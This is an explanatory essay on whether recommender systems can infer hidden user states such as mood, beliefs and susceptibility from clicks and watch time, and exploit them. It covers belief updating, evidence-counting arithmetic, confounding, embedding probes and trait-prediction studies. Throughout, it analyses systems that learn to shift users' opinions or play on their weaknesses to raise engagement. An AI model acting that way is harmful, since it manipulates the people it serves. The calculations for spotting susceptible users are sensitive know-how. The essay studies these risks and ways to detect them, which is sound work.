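# Can recommender systems infer and exploit users' hidden mental states?

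## What a recommender can see and what it would have to know

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large to browse. Netflix uses one for films, online shops use them for products, and social networks use them to order the posts in a feed. Early versions relied heavily on ratings. If two customers liked the same books, a new book that one of them liked would probably appeal to the other. Current systems learn mostly from actions people don't intend as ratings, such as clicking, buying or watching to the end.

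Records of that kind show what a person did but not why. They do not contain the person's mood or beliefs, or how easily one video changes what he or she will watch next. The latent user state is everything of this sort that affects behaviour but is not recorded in the log. Whether a system could exploit that state, perhaps without any engineer intending it, depends on how much the logged behaviour reveals about it and how much of that information the model picks up.

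### One recommendation from start to finish

X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published the code of its "For You" feed, which makes the steps unusually easy to follow. When someone opens the app, the system fetches their recent engagement history (such as likes, replies and shares) and the list of accounts they follow. A neural network turns this into a user embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the person for the model. A second network turns each post into a list of numbers too. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a similarity score. The highest-scoring posts become candidates, along with recent posts from accounts the person follows.

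A ranking network then uses the engagement history again to estimate, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen different responses, including liking, replying, lingering, and blocking or muting the author. Each probability has a weight, negative for responses like blocking, and the weighted sum largely determines the order of the feed. The person scrolls past nine posts and likes the tenth, and that like is added to the history that the next request will fetch.

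X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from this system, so no programmer has written a rule about angry posts or lonely users. If the ranking network responds to something like a user's mood, it does so because mood left a pattern in the engagement data that helped with prediction, and the code doesn't label that pattern as mood.

How much of the history survives in an embedding depends on how engineers build it. The simplest method is to average the embeddings of everything a person has watched, as the video search engine in *Personalizing Incremental Video Search with Hybrid Text and ID Embeddings* (2026) does. The paper lists this as a limitation. Averaging ignores order, so someone who drifted from comedy to conspiracy videos gets the same result as someone who watched the same videos in the reverse order. More elaborate systems keep more of the history.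 On the shopping site Taobao, *MUSE* (2025) draws on up to 100,000 past interactions per user to rank advertisements, and *ChronicleRec* (2026) compresses a very long history into a few vectors that the ranker can reuse for every candidate. But the training target in *ChronicleRec* is a recorded event, such as whether the user played the video or went on to buy, and such training favours information that helps predict these events. The model can therefore learn from a user's passing sadness only if it affects recorded behaviour, for example by reliably lengthening viewing.

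### Reward, policy and horizon

X's ranker predicts responses and sorts by a fixed formula. Reinforcement learning goes about it differently: the program improves by trial and error, receiving a number after each action, the reward, and adjusting so as to collect more of it. For a recommender the action is an item or a list of items, and the reward is usually a click, a like or some other sign of engagement. What the user gets out of the item is a separate quantity. *MTRec* (2025) names it the "mental reward" and treats it as unknown to the recommender. The rule that training arrives at, which recommendation to make in which situation, is the policy. (Sorting by a weighted score is a policy too, just one that nobody trained by reward.)

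In *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, Shani, Brafman and Heckerman (2002) give a commercial reason for considering more than the next sale. A site can suggest a video camera, which the customer will buy with probability 0.5, or a video recorder, with probability 0.6. The recorder is more likely to sell, but camera owners come back for accessories, so a system that counts later purchases may do better by suggesting the camera.

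The horizon is how far into the future rewards are counted. It can be a fixed number of steps, or it can be infinite, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a click *t* steps away is weighted by γ to the power *t*. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that this is equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends after each step. With γ at 0.9, the interaction would last ten steps on average. If a changed customer buys more, the same calculation that favours the camera will also favour changing the customer.

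Learners also differ in how they store what they have learned. A tabular learner keeps a separate value for every combination of state and action. Shani and colleagues describe a customer by the last few items chosen. With three items and a shop of 1,000 products, that already allows a billion states, nearly all of which no customer will ever reach. Function approximation replaces the table with a model, usually a neural network, that takes a description of the state and outputs estimated values. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) presents it as the solution when the table is too large for the computer's memory. Updating a table entry changes only that entry, whereas adjusting a network to one user's response also shifts its estimates for all similar users, which can extend a discovery to them or make it less precise.

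### Alice and Bob

In the shop, the state is a list of recent purchases, and the system has all of it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a thought experiment to show what such a record leaves out. Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a media platform. The platform has recommended the same three articles about student politics to each of them, and both have clicked on all three, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records may well be identical, but if the system now recommends an article on federal politics to both, Alice is more likely to read it.

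Because nothing in the record accounts for the difference, Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable, θ, for interests that the user's behaviour has not yet shown. This variable influences what the user does next, and what the user reads can influence it.

The standard mathematics for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling and colleagues introduce it with a robot that has a map of an office building but cannot tell one corridor corner from another. It has these parts:

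- a hidden state, which for a recommender is the user's actual condition;
- an action, here a recommendation;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after an action in the present one;
- an observation, such as a click or its absence, whose probability depends on the hidden state;
- a reward.

Since the state never shows itself, the best a system can do is hold a probability for every state the user might be in and revise these after each observation. Write *b*(*s*) for the present probability of state *s*. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new probability of state *s′* is

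$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum adjusts the old probabilities for any effect the recommendation had on the user. The factor in front then gives more weight to the states in which the observed response was likely. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 50 per cent to each of two states, "reads politics" and "follows friends". Users in the first state click on a federal politics article 60 per cent of the time, users in the second click 10 per cent of the time, and recommending one article doesn't change a user's state. A click raises the probability of "reads politics" to 86 per cent, and no click lowers it to 31 per cent.

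With real readers, the article may change the person who reads it. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework does not distinguish actions that gather information from actions that alter the world, because in general every action does both. When a recommender shows Bob a political article to test whether he cares about politics, it also exposes him to politics.

The technical literature calls the distribution *b* a "belief state", which can mislead because the belief is the system's. The belief states that Lu and Yang (2016) compute in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Recommender Systems* are vectors of numbers inferred from ratings, and they don't represent what any user thinks is true. In Sparr's thesis, by contrast, "user belief" is an attribute of the simulated user, namely a position on a political scale. The safer terms are "state estimate" for what the recorded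 history implies about the user and "user beliefs" for what the user thinks is true about the world.

Lu and Yang's vectors also provide less than the theory requires. They give a best guess at a user's interests and an item's features, but no probability distribution over the alternatives. A best guess is often enough, but not always. If the robot is nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, it should look for a sign before driving on, but with only a single guess it would have no reason to look. Most recommenders do not make even an explicit guess. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, they usually use recorded behaviour as a substitute for the hidden variable. *Fairness Begins with State* (2026) argues that this record is distorted, because what people click depends on what the system showed them and on what is already popular.

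The term "state transition" can mislead in the same way. In *Planning over Matrix-Factorization MDPs for Candidate Generation* (2026), the state changes each time the user consumes an item, and the system plans several items ahead. This state is the system's estimate of the user, so it can change even if the user doesn't. A recommender that plans ahead may therefore only be planning what it will learn about the user, which is different from planning to change them.

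### Four hidden things

Kasirzadeh and Evans note that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This works for their causal argument, which needs only one hidden variable, but we need to separate these terms to ask what can be inferred from a click log. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) distinguish them more carefully in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They treat preferences as one component of a larger internal state and cite separate studies for effects on behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences.

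Take four people who each watch a video about an air crash to the end. The first loves aviation and would happily watch an hour on jet engines tomorrow. That is a preference, a fairly lasting fact about what someone wants. The second has had a wretched day and is in the frame of mind for disasters, which will be gone by morning. That is a mood. (A gentler case of a passing state comes from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), where the same listener wants calm music while working and something else entirely when relaxing.)

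The third viewer thinks flying is dangerous. This is a user belief, a view about the world that can be right or wrong, and it can change while what the person wants stays the same. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) observes that one can keep somebody off a plane by talking about real recent crashes. The fourth viewer had no opinion about flying but cancels a holiday after watching the video. This viewer differs in susceptibility, which is how much a given exposure changes a person's later behaviour or beliefs.

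Susceptibility differs from the other three because it measures how much a person changes in response to a given amount of influence, not their current state. Someone can be obsessed with politics but hard to persuade, or indifferent to it but easily led. A recommender cannot infer susceptibility from one viewing. It needs at least the person's behaviour before and after the exposure, and some idea of what they would have done without it. Susceptibility is also the most useful of the four to any system that profits from changing people, because it shows which users are worth trying to influence.

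### A test for exploitation, and what slips past it

An incentive to change users' opinions doesn't show that a recommender will do so. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) diagrams how the incentive arises: content affects the user's opinions, opinions affect later clicks, and the system maximises clicks. Changing opinions may therefore increase clicks. For instance, more emotional users might be easier to predict and so yield more clicks. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list reasons why a system might never act on such an incentive, including too little data, too little training, and a training process that settles on another adequate solution.

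Kasirzadeh and Evans look at the learned policy instead. They compare it with the policy that the same training would produce in an otherwise identical world where recommendations have no effect on users' later preferences. They count the real policy as exploiting its influence over users if the two policies would recommend different things in even one state. They apply the idea to a simulation in which a table-based learner polarises artificial users.

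This test can be run without finding a component responsible for manipulation or settling what a program intends. But two runs of the same training can produce different policies by chance, so a fair comparison needs many runs in each world. The test also doesn't measure harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of maths exercises, and a good one would fail the test because its purpose is to change what students believe. And the test has to be run in a simulator, because nobody can switch off the influence of recommendations on real people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train systems to ignore any reward that comes through a user's opinions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, they report that effects that pass through opinions are impossible to measure by experiment beyond a single step. They also warn that a system with no incentive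 to shift opinions may still shift them steadily as a side effect of something else.

The most serious gap concerns people whom the system does not change. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item has some probability *p* of hooking the impulsive side, and if it does, the user continues to the next item without making a decision. Otherwise the reflective side chooses whether to stay. Once the reflective side has had enough, the user still goes through *p*/(1 − *p*) more items on average, which is one item if *p* is 0.5 and nine if *p* is 0.9. A platform that moves towards content with a higher *p* therefore gets longer sessions, at least until the reflective side decides to stop opening the app. In the model, the platform is trying to satisfy its users but mistakes long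 sessions for satisfaction.

The user's weakness does not change. Training in a world where recommendations cannot change anyone would produce the same policy, so the counterfactual test detects nothing. A companion test would check whether training would still have produced this policy for users without the weakness, who stop when they have had enough. Implicit exploitation here means that a learned policy does better by changing users or by using weaknesses they already have, though nobody specified either.

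Exploiting a user's weakness is rewarded immediately, while changing the user is rewarded only later. A system trained only to maximize the next click is therefore not directly rewarded for changing users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues caution, however, that engineers who keep retraining and tuning such a system for profit could themselves make it optimize for longer-term results. They suggest that the spread of angry posts and clickbait may partly result from exploiting weaknesses for immediate reward, but allow that supply and demand and the way networks spread content could explain much of it.

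### Three separate questions

A system could exploit Bob in particular only if three conditions hold. First, the log must contain the relevant information. If it records which photo accompanied each article, Bob's habit of clicking on photos of friends may show after a few dozen clicks, but if it records only topics, the habit will never show. Second, the embedding must preserve that information. A model that averages article topics discards the photos, even if the log holds every one. Third, the policy must use the information. Even if the embedding separates Bob from Alice perfectly, the ranking might not depend on the difference.

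If the answer to the first question is no, the system cannot target Bob personally, because no later processing can recover information the log never contained. Exploitation is still possible, because a system that shows everyone clickbait profits from the people who cannot resist it, even if it never identifies them.

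## What clicks and watch time can reveal in principle

In the federal politics article example, a single click was strong evidence because the two kinds of reader behaved so differently. Most differences between people are far smaller. A mood or a weakness may shift someone's click rate by a few percentage points, so a system can detect it only by combining many weak pieces of evidence, if at all.

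### How many impressions it takes

Suppose an app has two types of user, susceptible and steady. Both normally click on 30 per cent of the posts they see. Susceptible users click on 40 per cent of the posts that follow a provocative one, while steady users stay at 30 per cent. The system has learned these rates from earlier users and now has to infer which type a new user is.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow here in the form of odds. Among the posts that follow a provocative one, each click multiplies the odds that the user is susceptible by 0.40/0.30, or 1.33. Each post the user ignores multiplies them by 0.60/0.70, or 0.86. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so a click adds 0.288 to the log odds and an ignored post subtracts 0.154. A susceptible user clicks on four such posts in ten, which makes the average gain per post

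$$D = 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.0226$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two click rates, and it measures how fast evidence builds up in favour of the true one. Starting from even odds, the system reaches odds of 20 to 1 when the log odds reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 3.0 / 0.0226 ≈ 130 impressions (an impression is one item shown to one user). If the provocative post raises the rate only to 0.32, the divergence drops to 0.00094, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 3,200 impressions. The divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the difference, so an effect one-fifth the size needs about 25 times the data.

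These figures are averages, and they overstate how easily the system can identify susceptible users. After 130 impressions, about 12 per cent of susceptible users will, by chance, have clicked so rarely that they look more like the steady type. If only one user in a hundred is susceptible, the odds that a given user is susceptible start at 1 to 99, and 130 impressions raise the probability to only about 17 per cent. Only posts that follow a provocative one count, so if those make up a tenth of the feed, the user has to scroll past 1,300 posts to produce 130 useful impressions.

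A ranking system may not need odds of 20 to 1, though. A psychologist would want strong evidence before calling anyone susceptible, but a system that makes the same small bet on millions of users can gain overall with odds of 2 to 1.

Watch time speeds up the inference because its evidence adds to the evidence from clicks. If watch times follow a bell curve and the averages of the two types lie a fifth of a standard deviation apart, each viewing contributes about 0.02 to the log odds, nearly as much as the clicks do. If clicks and watch times also vary independently within each type, using both reduces the number of impressions needed from 130 to about 70. In practice, people tend to watch what they click on, so the signals overlap and the reduction is smaller.

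### What makes a summary of the history sufficient

In this example the system can discard nearly the whole log. Of the posts that follow a provocation, it needs only the number the user clicked and the number the user ignored. The order doesn't matter because the user's type never changes.

A summary of this kind is sufficient: once the system has it, the rest of the history would not improve any prediction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) puts this formally. A summary *b* of the history is sufficient if, for every quantity *f* that depends on the future,

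$$\mathbb{E}[f(\text{future}) \mid b] = \mathbb{E}[f(\text{future}) \mid \text{history}]$$

If the latent user state can change, two counts are no longer enough. A bad mood fades, so an angry reply from an hour ago is better evidence of the user's current mood than one from last week. The full probability distribution over states, updated after each response, is still a sufficient summary of the history, including for choosing actions. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) explains that the best long-term reward available after a given history depends on that history only through this distribution.

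Estimating a user's mental state by explicit calculation is hard. *MindZero* (2026) treats inferring a person's beliefs and goals from behaviour as a Bayesian calculation and notes two obstacles: there are infinitely many possible mental states, and the system would have to work out what a person in each candidate state would do. A recommender that has something like an estimate of a user's mental state therefore most likely acquired it as a by-product of training.

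### Why susceptibility is harder to infer than interest

Interest shows up in how often a person clicks, so someone who loves aviation clicks on aviation videos more often than other people do. Susceptibility is the difference between a person's click rate with an exposure and their click rate without it, and nobody can observe both at the same moment.

The example of the two types made the problem too easy by giving everyone the same normal click rate of 30 per cent. A real user who clicks on 40 per cent of posts after a provocation may click on 40 per cent of everything, so the system has to compare each user's click rate after provocative posts with the same user's rate after other posts. If it must distinguish a user whose rate rises from 30 to 40 per cent after provocative posts from one who clicks at a steady 35 per cent, reaching 20 to 1 now takes about 270 impressions of each kind,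 or 540 in all.

That calculation still assumes that provocative posts arrive at random moments. In a real feed, the recommender shows them when it predicts a click. A user might be unaffected by provocative posts but click at a rate of 0.25 on calm evenings and 0.40 on agitated ones. If the recommender detects signs of agitation and shows 80 per cent of its provocative posts on agitated evenings and 80 per cent of its bland posts on calm ones, the log will show a click rate of 0.37 around provocative posts and 0.28 around bland ones. That is a gap of nine percentage points, even though the provocative posts had no effect on the user.

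Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor, here the agitation, influences both the exposure and the response. Confounding can occur even on a platform whose own software made every choice and could have recorded every input. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) show in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that ordinary engineering introduces it. When one team's model leaves out a feature that another team's model used to select the items, that feature acts as a hidden common cause even though it is in the database.

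The solution is to vary recommendations in ways that do not depend on the user's state. The simplest way is to insert some items at random, and *When Category Means Move* (2026) audits recommendation logs of this kind. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) presents a method with a weaker requirement. If an algorithm already makes partly random choices, it is enough to record, next to each item shown, another item the algorithm could have shown and how likely each was. The paper proves that such a log identifies causal effects even when unobserved factors drive both the user's preferences and the choice of candidates.

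However, it identifies only an average over users and pairs of items. Estimating one person's susceptibility requires many varied exposures of that person, or data from similar users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) discusses a further weakness of randomised trials on a platform. The recommender learns from everybody's data, so changing what one group watches can alter the comparison group's feeds. This effect was probably limited in that field experiment, partly because each user's embedding depended mainly on the user's own history.

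Unless a recommender deliberately varies what it shows, its logs tend to become less informative over time. Lu and Yang describe a cycle in which each new model trains on responses to the previous model's choices, and the pool of recommended items shrinks with every round. If someone's feed has narrowed to cooking videos, the logs contain no evidence of how that person would react to conspiracy videos.

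Trying out recommendations to learn about a user also has a side effect. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a user's preferences as an arrow *p* and each item as an arrow *q*, both of length one. The user's liking for the item is the product *p*·*q*, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation the preference moves to

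$$p + \eta\,(p \cdot q)\,q$$

rescaled to length one. People drift towards what they like and away from what they dislike, and η sets how fast. With η at 0.1, twenty recommendations of an item the user barely likes, at 0.2, raise the liking to about 0.8. By the time the system has measured the preference thoroughly, it has largely created it.

Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which a system could still recover the original preferences, but their calculation assumes that η is known. In this model, η is the user's susceptibility, which is the hardest quantity to infer. Carroll and colleagues likewise give all their simulated users the same preference flexibility, so there are no differences in susceptibility for a system to discover.

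In the same model, exploiting a user's changeability can take far less information than measuring it. A recommender can collect nearly the maximum reward without estimating *p*. It only has to determine which of two opposite items the user leans towards, because repeating any item on that side makes the user like it more. Dean and Morgenstern's algorithm tries one item for a while, adds up the noisy responses, and switches to the other if the total is negative.

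### When different states produce the same clicks

More data helps distinguish mental states only if those states lead to different behaviour somewhere in the log. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) compare behavioural records to sonar. A submarine needs physics to work out its surroundings from echoes, because physics relates distance to the time a sound takes to return. Inferring a mental state from clicks similarly requires a theory of how such states produce clicks, and better predictions of the clicks do not supply that theory.

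Their example is a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner has been controlling a weakness for crisps by buying small bags. The pantry detects that the crisps always run out and orders bigger bags. An empty bag leaves the same record whether the owner ate the crisps out of weakness or considered preference.

This is a serious problem for a designer who wants to serve the owner's considered preferences, but not for a system rewarded by consumption, for which bigger bags are the right order under either explanation.

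In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) encountered the ambiguity of user feedback on a live service. They cite laboratory studies of news reading and music listening in which people disliked half of what they had clicked on, and they point out that no algorithm can infer satisfaction from feedback without assuming something about how the two are related. Their method assumes that users are indifferent to most recommendations and looks for responses that depend strongly on which item was shown. Such a response shows that the item mattered to the user, but not whether the user loved or hated it.

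In a simulation, a version with only two user states, "satisfied" and "not satisfied", alternated between pleasing users and annoying them. On an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, the same version produced 34 per cent more dislikes than the existing system, with an uncertainty range of 14 to 56 per cent. More clicks could not fix this, but adding a third state, "dissatisfied", and a rule from outside the data that pressing dislike never signals satisfaction stopped the swings in the simulation. On the live service, these changes reduced the estimated increase in dislikes to 7 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

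How people choose also affects how much their choices reveal. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a moderator who recommends actions to the players of a game. The moderator sees what the players do but not their utilities (how much each outcome is worth to them). One kind of player always takes the best available action. The other is noisier and may take any action at least as good as the recommended one, but is more likely to take actions that offer a larger gain.

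Perfectly rational players reveal less than noisy ones. Alanqary and colleagues construct two games in which the player has different utilities but the same best action after every possible recommendation, so no amount of observation can tell the games apart. A noisy player also shows which second-best options beat the recommended one. The moderator can adjust the recommendation until a given alternative stops being worthwhile, and from enough of these tipping points it can calculate how the gains and losses compare. For nearly all games in which no action is pointless, this recovers the utilities up to a choice of scale and zero point, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperatures in different numbers.

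Noise was an obstacle in the click example because it increased the number of impressions needed, but here it increases what unlimited data could reveal. The two results are compatible, and together they weaken the idea that people are hard to read because they are inconsistent. The theorem does not carry over directly to a feed, because it assumes that utilities stay fixed and that the moderator can try any recommendation. A feed changes its users and mostly shows them what they already click on.

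### What training to predict preserves

Suppose the log does contain the evidence, and a model is trained to predict the next click. If the model gives susceptible and steady users the same embedding, it has to predict the same click rate for both after a provocative post. If the true rates are 0.30 and 0.40 and the two types are equally common, its best prediction is 0.35. The usual training penalty, logarithmic loss, grows with the gap between the predicted and true probabilities. Predicting 0.35 for both types raises the loss by 0.0055 per post compared with predicting each rate separately, which is a little under 1 per cent of the total loss. If the rates are 0.30 and 0.32, merging the types raises the loss by only about 0.04 per cent.

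Training pushes the model to distinguish the types in the first case but barely does so in the second, where a model with limited capacity will use it for something else. The model may drop any information that doesn't improve its predictions.

Which distinctions improve the model's predictions depends on the feed that produced the log. If that feed never showed provocative posts, the two types behaved identically, and the model predicts just as well after merging them. Training to predict also doesn't distinguish causes from coincidences. In the case of the agitated evenings, the model keeps the link between provocative posts and clicks because it helps prediction, although the posts caused none of the clicks.

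A model trained to predict the next response may also retain information that matters only for later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They generated strings of symbols from small machines with three to five hidden states and trained transformers to predict the next symbol. Because they had built the machines, they could calculate the ideal estimate of the hidden state at every point. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple model that estimates a chosen quantity from weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. The probe closely recovered the ideal estimates, but when the researchers shuffled the estimates among the inputs, it could not recover them.

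One of their machines emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the third is unpredictable without it. The trained network retained this kind of information, which matters only for later predictions. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the ideal state estimates (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95), but only loosely matched differences in the next-symbol prediction (0.31). A similar case in a feed would be a post that doesn't change the user's next click but makes them more likely to click on something similar tomorrow.

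For this machine, Shai and colleagues found the full estimate only when they combined all the layers of the network. The last layer had lost much of it. Many recommenders use only the final layer's output as the user embedding, so a network could form a detailed estimate of someone's state but produce an embedding that contains less of that detail.

The same structure also appears in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward, as *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes. It also appears in models that were not trained on these particular machines. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six publicly available language models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 such machines, most of them newly invented. Linear probes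 again recovered the state estimates, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the estimate inside a model with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to match, but inserting an arbitrary estimate did not move them towards the target.

The language models needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions settled, because they had to infer how an unfamiliar machine behaved as well as which state it was in. A recommender has already learned from millions of earlier users how people generally behave, so a new user's history only has to show what kind of person they are and what state they are in now.

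But the evidence comes from conditions much easier than a feed. Shai and colleagues used alphabets of two or three symbols, and they expect that in realistic settings a network could hold the estimate only in compressed form. Balcells and colleagues chose machines with little randomness, while a user who clicks three times in ten behaves mostly at random. One of their models also typically predicted only as well as a simple rule that looks at the last four or so letters, even though its internal state estimate was more detailed.

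A system that learns from reward has a different reason to keep information. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks using only reward, on tasks such as a maze where a sign at the entrance shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a long corridor. During training, the information a network's memory carried about the true state estimate rose to about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.7. Networks whose memories carried more of this information generally earned more reward.

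The researchers then added variables that drifted at random and did not affect the reward. The network received noisy readings of these too, and as it learned, its memory held less and less information about them. The filtering was incomplete, and with four such variables the memory still held more information about them than about the maze. By the same logic, a recommender trained on long-term engagement would learn to track a user's anxiety if that information changed which recommendation produced the most engagement. If every user responded best to the same post, anxious or not, training would not encourage the recommender to track anxiety.

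### Why no coordinate needs to mean "gullible"

Even if an embedding separates anxious users from calm ones, nothing in the training requires any one of its numbers to be an anxiety score. X's system, for example, computes a similarity score from a user's list of numbers and a post's. If the user is at (3, 1) and the post is at (2, 0), the score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0, or 6. Rotating both points by 45 degrees around the origin moves the user to roughly (1.41, 2.83) and the post to roughly (1.41, 1.41), but the score is still 6. Rotating all users and posts this way would therefore leave every recommendation the same. If the first number measured anxiety before the rotation, measuring it afterward would take a combination of both numbers.

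Training that depends only on such scores cannot prefer one version to the other, so which trait ends up in which coordinate is an accident. (More complicated networks are not fully indifferent to rotation, but they have no reason to line up their coordinates with psychological terms either.)

A network can still organise the information neatly. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of 432 symbols, with nothing in the data to show that there were five. A full joint description of the hidden states needs 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately needs ten. The trained transformer used about ten, with each process in its own set of directions at right angles to the others. Even when the processes were not fully independent, the network at first treated them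 separately, which made it less accurate, and added the interactions later. If user models behave similarly, mood and interests might occupy separate directions in an embedding, but a single direction can involve hundreds of coordinates.

A ranking model can use a trait that is spread across several coordinates of a user's embedding, because it takes weighted sums of the coordinates. If training finds weights that pick out the users who click more after provocative posts, the ranking will depend on that weighted sum. The weights define a direction in the embedding space, which need not correspond to any concept in psychology. It might combine a little anxiety with late-night use and fast scrolling, in whatever proportions best predicted clicks. An auditor who inspects the coordinates one by one may therefore find nothing that looks like gullibility. To look for it properly, the auditor needs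 people whose gullibility is known from another source, such as a questionnaire, and a probe to test whether it can be predicted from their embeddings.

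## What has been read out of user histories and embeddings

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known early test of whether behaviour can predict what people report about themselves. The researchers studied the Likes of more than 58,000 Facebook users. They compressed each person's Likes into a shorter list of numbers and fitted a regression to those numbers, which amounts to training a probe on a user embedding. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Data Science Lab, the model distinguished gay men from heterosexual men in 88 per cent of cases, African Americans from white Americans in 95 per cent, and Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent.

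These percentages describe comparisons between pairs of people. The model gave a randomly chosen Democrat a higher "Democrat" score than a randomly chosen Republican 85 per cent of the time. This figure is called the AUROC, and it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. When one group is rare, the AUROC can be high even if most of the people the model assigns to that group do not belong to it.

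Personality was harder to predict. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that predictions of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) had correlations with questionnaire scores of between 0.29 and 0.43. It also notes that a correlation of 0.40 means the two measures share only 16 per cent of their variance. But the questionnaire is itself a noisy measure. For openness, the prediction was nearly as accurate as having the same person retake the test.

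### Stable traits

Much of what a recommender logs is less deliberate than a public Like. Later studies have tried other records, with similar results. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Facebook Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43 (*Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*).

Music gives a weaker signal. In *From Beats to Breaches*, Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026) used data collected by an earlier team to predict 15 attributes of 739 Spotify users from their public playlists, about 14 per person. They described each playlist with 111 numbers, such as the average tempo and the artists' popularity. They measured accuracy with macro F1, which rewards a model for finding the members of each class without including other people, counts rare classes as much as common ones, and has a maximum of 1. The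 best models scored 0.61 for smoking, 0.59 for alcohol and between 0.35 and 0.44 for the five personality traits.

It is hard to tell how far those last figures are above chance. The paper compares them with a "random" classifier that scores between 0.04 and 0.20 on the traits, with no variation between test groups. Scores from random guessing would vary, so this baseline looks like a program that always gives the same answer. If each trait had three levels, random guessing could score up to about a third, which would leave a much smaller margin. A smaller margin would fit the psychological literature, which according to *MusicTwins* (2026) generally finds small associations between musical preferences and the Big Five.

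A streaming company has more data than these researchers had, including what people skipped and what time of day they listened, and it has millions of users to learn from. But a playlist that someone has named and made public may reveal more about how they see themselves than their listening log does. The study therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a platform could infer.

### Mental health, and why a poor diagnosis can still pay

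In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,590 TikTok users a questionnaire adapted from a Facebook addiction scale, covering topics such as withdrawal, relapse and conflict with the rest of life. Of these users, 107 requested their data from TikTok, as European law allows, and shared it with the researchers. The data contained 4.2 million video views in all. Based on their questionnaire answers, 39 of the 107 were in the group "highly likely" to be addicted, though social media addiction is not an established clinical diagnosis.

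These 39 people watched for an average of 1 hour and 27 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes in the least addicted group, and they came back to the app every four to five hours instead of every nine. Within a session, they watched about the same share of videos to the end as everyone else and did not differ significantly in how often they liked or shared them.

The best classifier used viewing time, session size, the gaps between sessions and the number of cheerful videos watched. It flagged about 27 people as highly addicted, 18 of them correctly, and missed the other 21 in that group. Yang and colleagues conclude that predicting addiction from usage alone is rather difficult. They add that a platform would have more information, such as a user's social network and finer details of activity. But they chose the features because these had differed between the groups in the same 107 people,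 which tends to make a classifier look more accurate than it would be on new people.

Call logs, text message data and location, which recommenders do not usually have, can reveal more. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, a systematic review, describes a model that used these data from the two weeks before a standard depression questionnaire. It detected 98 per cent of the people with significant symptoms (sensitivity) and correctly ruled out such symptoms in 93 per cent of the others (specificity).

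When a condition is rare, most of the people a model flags may not have it, even if the model's accuracy figures are good. Suppose that 5 per cent of users have some vulnerability, and a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80 per cent. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 40 of the 50 who are vulnerable and 190 of the 950 who are not, so only about 17 per cent of the 230 flagged users would be vulnerable. At the same prevalence, about 42 per cent of the people the depression model flagged would be true cases. For the TikTok classifier, the figure would be about 16 per cent if its error rates stayed the same.

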